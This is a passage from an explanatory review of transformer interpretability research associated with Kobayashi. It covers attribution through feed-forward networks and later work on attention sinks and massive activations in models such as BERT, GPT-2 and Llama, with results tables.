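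The group solved this with integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a function's output among its inputs. It raises all the inputs together from zero to their actual values in small steps, adding up how much each input changes the output along the way. In the example, the total rises from 0 to 2, where the slope of ReLU is always 1, so the method assigns 3 to the first token and −1 to the second, which add up to the correct output of 2. The same procedure works for GELU, a smoother function similar to ReLU that BERT and GPT-2 use.

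The choice of method still matters in some cases. If the contributions are 1 and −3, the output is 0 and integrated gradients assigns 0 to both tokens, even though the −3 causes the zero. Shapley values, which average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, are 0.5 and −0.5. The group compared the two methods on BERT-tiny with ten short inputs and got similar overall results. For a text of 15 tokens, Shapley values took more than 15 minutes to compute, while integrated gradients took less than a second.

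*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) handles the activation with a rule that gives the same shares as Kobayashi and colleagues' integrated gradients. If the contributions add up to S and the activation turns S into g(S), *DecompX* multiplies each contribution by g(S)/S. Integrated gradients from zero multiplies each contribution by the average slope of g between 0 and S, which equals g(S)/S when g(0) = 0. Kobayashi and colleagues nonetheless call the *DecompX* rule a coarse linear approximation and describe their own split as free of approximation. The methods do differ elsewhere, for example in how they handle biases.

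### What the feed-forward network changes

The group analysed eleven masked language models (nine BERTs and two RoBERTas) and two models that predict the next word, GPT-2 and OPT, each with about 120 million parameters. For each text, they made a table of every token's contribution to every other token, before and after each component. The *contextualization change* is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two tables, so 0 means the component left the order of contributions unchanged.

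| Component | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Layer normalization | 0.27 | 0.38 |

These are averages over the layers. The feed-forward network had the largest effect in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2.

To find out which connections the network strengthens, the group took the 50 most amplified pairs of tokens in each layer and sorted them by hand. Many of the pairs form words or phrases. In BERT's first two layers they include "soap" and "opera", "art" and "deco", and "Marshall" and "Islands". In GPT-2 they include "sever" and "al" in the first layer and "rather" and "than" in the third. In BERT's eleventh layer, many pairs are two occurrences of the same word. Amplification had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.14 with how strongly two tokens tend to appear together, so simple co-occurrence does not explain it. Only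 one author did the sorting, though, and the top 50 pairs may not represent the thousands of others.

The residual connection and layer normalization then cancel much of this effect. In most layers, the residual connection adds back a vector more than twice as long as the feed-forward network's output. Layer normalization then shrinks the coordinates where that output is most extreme. In the layers where the feed-forward network had a large effect, the correlation between a coordinate's learned scaling factor and the size of the output there ranged from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2.

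When the group ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest factors, about 8 out of 768, the feed-forward network's average contextualization change in BERT fell to 0.09, less than half of the original 0.21. In GPT-2 almost nothing remained of it (0.02, compared with 0.15 before). The group reads this as a sign of redundant processing. It could also partly result from the measure, because a few extreme coordinates can dominate Euclidean length even if the model makes little use of them. In GPT-2, where little of the change remains, this explanation seems at least as likely as redundancy.

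### From one layer to the final prediction

All three of Kobayashi's papers describe one component or one layer at a time. DecompX follows each input token's vector through every layer and the final classifier, without reducing it to a length. Each token gets a positive or negative number for each possible answer, and these numbers add up to the model's score for that answer. Keeping the whole vectors also avoids the objection about direction, since opposing vectors cancel as they do in the model.

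To test the method, Modarressi and colleagues masked the words it ranked most important and measured how far a BERT model's accuracy on film reviews fell. Accuracy, averaged over different amounts of masking, was 40.8% with DecompX's ranking, 57.7% with the ranking from Ferrando and colleagues' method, and 67.1% with GlobEnc's. When they instead kept only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, accuracy fell 2.6 points from 92.9%. Including the classifier made more difference than including the feed-forward network. DecompX is the better tool for explaining a particular answer, while Kobayashi's layer-by-layer method is more useful for studying what each component does.

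The largest models in these experiments have around 350 million parameters, and Kobayashi and colleagues warn that the layer-by-layer method would take a lot of computation for models with billions. The shortcut g(S)/S would avoid the numerical integration, but the method would still have to track a separate vector for every pair of tokens. For a passage of 122 tokens, that means 14,884 vectors of 3,072 numbers each inside every feed-forward network of BERT-base.

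## 2023 to 2026: joint work on reasoning, Japanese models and attention sinks

From 2023 on, Kobayashi also contributed to papers that other researchers led. Three of these test how language models handle particular words and examples. The most recent ones, from 2026, examine why some tokens receive heavy attention regardless of their meaning, a puzzle from his first paper.

### Informative words, negation and decisive examples

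A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a single vector, so that a search engine, for instance, can compare sentences by comparing their vectors. Developers often improve encoders with contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related sentences together and pushes unrelated ones apart. In *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (2023), Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues showed that encoders learn from this training to give informative words more weight, although they are not explicitly trained to do so.

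They measured informativeness in two ways. A word's self-information is −log P(word), which is high for rare words. Its information gain is high if the words around it differ a lot from the words in text generally. "The" can appear next to almost anything, so its information gain is low. They linked information gain to the length of a word's vector theoretically, and in experiments they measured each word's weight with integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The result fits the 2020 finding that rare words tend to have longer transformed vectors in BERT.

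In *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) gave language models simple logical arguments and changed a word such as "plausible" to "implausible". This change flips the answer but leaves the reasoning the same. Some of the arguments were about fictional entities, so the models could not rely on remembered facts. Dozens of models did not reliably handle the negated word, and each model family had its own weaknesses. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

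The third paper, Ye and colleagues' *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2025), is closer to Kobayashi's main subject. Input attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to a model's answer. To test them, the group built prompts in which only one example shows which rule applies. If a prompt shows that "aba" becomes "a" and "cdc" becomes "c", for instance, the rule could be to take the first letter or the last. A further example in which "efg" becomes "e" shows that it is the first. A good method should give that example the highest score. One simple method did best, and gradient-based methods generally became less reliable as the models grew. This is a concern for the field because researchers developed many of these methods on models the size of BERT.

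### PLaMo 2

Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of language models built mainly for Japanese. Kobayashi lists himself as one of its 22 authors. The names are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't show what each person contributed.

The models start from a design called Samba, which combines attention over nearby tokens with layers that carry a running summary of the text. Further training moved them to full attention so that they could handle 32,000 tokens at once. Japanese text is relatively scarce, so the company trained on large amounts of synthetic text as well. It made an 8-billion-parameter model by cutting down a larger one, and the result performs about as well as the company's earlier 100-billion-parameter model. Post-training used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and merging, which combines several trained models into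 one.

The company also quantized the models, which means storing their numbers at lower precision to save memory. Extreme values make this difficult. If 256 levels cover the range from −1,000 to 1,000, they lie about 8 apart, and any value between −3.9 and 3.9 rounds to zero. PLaMo 2 lost little accuracy, but the general problem is one reason researchers are interested in massive activations, which usually occur at the same tokens as attention sinks.

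### Three possible causes of a sink

In March 2026, Raito Kiya and Satoki Ohashi of Tohoku University each led a Japanese paper on attention sinks. Both papers have the same nine authors, with Kobayashi last.

In *Attention SinkおよびMassive Activationの発生機序の分解*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of sinks and massive activations in Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta. Every text in this model begins with a special start token, which is the usual sink. This token differs from others in three ways: it has its own embedding (the stored vector with which a token enters the model), its position index is always 0, and it can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it.

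To test the embedding's role, the group swapped the start token with a token from the middle of the text. In layer 1, the sink and the massive activation moved with the start token. By layer 3, the ordinary token now in first position had also become a sink. Both the start token and the first position seem to cause sinks, the token immediately and the position after a few layers.

The group traced the immediate effect to the start token's key, the vector that other tokens' queries are compared with. In layer 1, this key is much shorter than the key for the average of all other embeddings, at 26.2 against 100.6. But its cosine with the average query is higher, at 0.521 against 0.010, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. An attention score depends on the key's length times this cosine, which is about 13.6 for the start token and 1.0 for the average token. Gu, Pang and colleagues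 (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, had already found a small angle between the first token's key and other tokens' queries. The new finding is that the start token's embedding produces this alignment before the model has processed any context.

The group tested the effect of the position index by calculation rather than by changing the running model. Llama uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The start token's score stayed high whatever index the group gave it, and no index gave the average token a consistently high score, so index 0 is unlikely to be the cause.

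To test the role of self-attention, the group blocked all attention to the first token in every layer, so the second token could attend only to itself. The sink moved to the second token. This result alone proves little, since a blocked token cannot be a sink, but blocking the first token only in layer 1 had the same effect, even though that token was available again from layer 2 on. Blocking it only in layer 2 did not move the sink. The group then forced tokens at other positions to attend only to themselves, and these also became sinks with massive activations.

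Llama-2-7B, an older and larger model, however, has no sink in layer 1, even at the start token, and blocking the first token in layer 2 alone is enough to move the sink. Kiya's group took this to mean that the sink in Llama-2 comes from computation over several layers rather than from the start token's embedding. They showed in their next paper that the start token still matters in Llama-2.

### Why attending only to itself matters

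That paper appeared in English in September 2026, again with Kobayashi as last author. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to five models. They counted a position as a sink in a head if it received an average weight above 0.3. The table gives the share of heads in which position 16 was a sink.

| Model | Ordinary token | Start token moved there | Ordinary token forced to attend only to itself |
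|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1% | 76% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 43% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 64% | 15% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | does not apply | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | does not apply | 47% |

The last two models do not add a start token. In all five, forcing self-attention only in layers 1 to 3 produced at least 90% of the full effect. This time the group also gave the first token's key a random position index inside the running models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell only from 92% to 91%.

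The group's explanation is that a token attending only to itself receives its own value vector unmixed, a state they call "Value-non-mixing", while every other token receives an average of several. To separate this state from a token's attention to itself, they used texts that repeat one token. All the value vectors in such a text are the same, so averaging them changes nothing, however the attention is spread. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position in these texts. When the group put a different token in second or third place, the activations appeared only before it and faded afterwards. The effect was clear in three of the five models, weaker in Mistral and almost absent in Pythia.

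Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, reached much the same explanation in March, and their simplified model shows why mixing matters. Suppose every value vector has length 1 and a cosine of *a* with a shared direction, and is otherwise random. If a token gives weights pⱼ to itself and the tokens before it, then the expected squared length of its attention output is

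a² + (1 − a²) Σⱼ pⱼ²

For the first token the sum is 1, so the length is 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens the sum is 0.1, and with a = 0.5 the length is about 0.57. In Llama-3.2-3B, the actual length after the first layer's attention falls from 1.37 at the first position to 1.05 at position 64. The feed-forward networks then amplify this difference into a massive activation. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that, in each, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* also starts from the averaging of value vectors. Several groups arrived at the same mechanism independently, so it is probably right for Llama-like models.

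Not every model uses this mechanism. Peng and colleagues found that removing the start token from Mistral cut the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%. They attribute this to training with a sliding window, where later tokens lose access to the first one, so the model never learns to use the first position itself. This may explain Mistral's weak response in the September experiments.

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) replaced the first position's vector with the second's, and average attention to the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.017. Erasing the first token's own embedding made almost no difference. The first token still attended only to itself after its position vector was replaced, so attending only to itself is not enough to create a sink in GPT-2.

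In Llama-like models, the main rival explanation was RoPE. Ruscio (2025) argued that the first token is an easy target for attention because it is the only one RoPE does not rotate. The random-index experiment counts against this, although it changed only the first token's key, not the queries. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, also point to the first token's isolation as one way such models can tell absolute positions apart.

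### Does the sink work as a constant bias?

In 2020, Kobayashi's group found that BERT's separator token receives much attention but adds little, because its transformed vectors are short. Gu and colleagues found that the first token in Llama-3-8B also has unusually short value vectors. They concluded that a sink mainly stores surplus attention and contributes nothing to the values. Ohashi, Kiya and colleagues (2026), in *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈*, tested whether the sink instead adds nearly the same vector to every token in every text, as a bias would.

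They split the output of attention for token *i* in the same way as norm-based analysis does:

yᵢ = u_sink,i + u_others,i + b

Here u_sink,i is the vector that the start of the text adds, u_others,i is the sum of what all other tokens add, and b is the layer's explicit bias, which many recent models lack. The group ran five models on 100 web texts of 512 tokens each. In most layers, u_sink was 0.2 to 0.5 times as long as u_others, which is large for a single token. It also pointed in almost the same direction everywhere, and in many layers one direction accounted for over 80% of its total squared length. Its variation around its average was about 1% to 10% of its squared length, compared with nearly 100% for the other tokens.

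If u_sink is really constant, a fixed vector should be able to replace it. The group's method, Static Sink Patching, computes the average u_sink for each layer in advance and uses it for every token of a new text:

yᵢ(new) = yᵢ − u_sink,i + μ

where μ is that average. As a control, the group deleted u_sink without adding μ. They then measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

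| Model | Explicit bias in attention | Original perplexity | Replaced, all layers | Deleted, all layers | Replaced, middle layers | Deleted, middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | no | 6.94 | +0.16 | +2.38 | 0.00 | +0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | no | 7.00 | +0.28 | +1.75 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 10.44 | +7.31 | +4.94 | 0.00 | +0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 11.25 | +2.31 | +1.31 | +0.19 | +0.56 |
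| Pythia-6.9B | yes | 11.81 | +6.81 | +58.19 | +1.38 | +93.19 |

Mistral and Llama-2 fit the idea well. Deleting the sink's vector clearly damages both models, and replacing it with a constant repairs most of the damage. The damage also shows that the vector contributes something in these models, contrary to the view that a sink only stores attention.

Ohashi and colleagues suggest that in models with an explicit bias, the bias supplies the constant part and the sink carries more variable information. The table only weakly supports this. Qwen3 has no bias in attention, yet replacement with a constant hurts it more than deletion does. Pythia has a bias, but replacement with a constant still avoids most of the damage that deletion causes.

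Depth seems to matter more. In the middle layers, replacement does less harm than deletion in all five models, and none in three of them. Most of the harm in Qwen3 comes from the first 30% of layers, where replacement alone adds 6.19, possibly because the sink forms late in this model. According to Sun and colleagues, massive activations first appear in the seventh of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, but in the second of Llama-2-7B's 32. Before the sink forms, the first token may still behave like an ordinary one, so an average vector would be a poor substitute.

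The general idea that a sink acts as a bias is older. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) collects earlier evidence, including a study that found sinks add nearly the same vector to every token. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes that this vector cancels an unwanted push from ordinary tokens. Their value vectors tend to share a direction, so many tiny attention weights can add up to a push that way. When the researchers set the sink's vector to zero, the outputs of the quietest heads moved back towards the shared direction.

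### Do massive activations cause sinks?

In the first of the March papers, massive activations appeared at the first token in layer 2 and the sink in layer 3, which suggested that the activations lead to the sink. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that massive activations arise one layer before sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations come two layers before the sink in GPT-2 and one layer before it in Pythia, but at the same time in Llama.

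A few huge entries in the first token's vector may explain why it draws so much attention. These models normalize each vector before attention, which leaves the other entries close to zero. For example, dividing (1000, 1, 2) by its length gives almost exactly (1, 0.001, 0.002), and (1000, 3, −1) gives nearly the same result. The first token's key is therefore almost constant from text to text, which makes it easy for queries to match. When Ran-Milo and colleagues cut the link between the three largest coordinates and the keys in GPT-2, attention to the first token fell by about a third. Doing the same to three random coordinates had no effect.

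But sinks can form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with one change at a time.

| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalization replaced by a function that limits each entry separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
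| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| A gate on each attention head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |

Extra normalization removes most of the massive activation but barely changes the sinks. Training only on later positions makes the activations ten times as large and produces far fewer sinks. Massive activations are therefore probably part of how sinks form in current designs, but a model trained under different conditions forms them in another way.

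During training, the influence may even run the other way, from attention sinks to massive activations. When many later tokens attend to the first one, the training signals from all of them flow back through it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening this flow through the value vectors shrank the massive activations, but the sinks remained.

The last row of the table concerns a gate, a number computed from the current token that scales a head's output. The gate lets the model turn a head down directly, and both phenomena nearly disappear. This supports the old no-op explanation, in which a head puts its attention on an empty token when it has nothing useful to add. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) adds that gating weakens the training signal that reaches the sink through the value vectors. Another remedy, which OpenAI used in its gpt-oss models,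 gives each head an artificial sink with a learned score. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that this sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but that the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, left the artificial sink out of its final design.

It is less clear whether developers should remove sinks at all. Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that standard attention needs them for certain tasks in which the correct output depends on a trigger. Peng and colleagues found that helping the sink form earlier in training improved their models about as much as gating did. Sinks themselves may do little harm, and there is a stronger practical case for removing massive activations, which make quantization harder. Kiya and colleagues hope their findings will help with this, but they have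 not yet tested whether mixing the value vectors makes a model easier to quantize.
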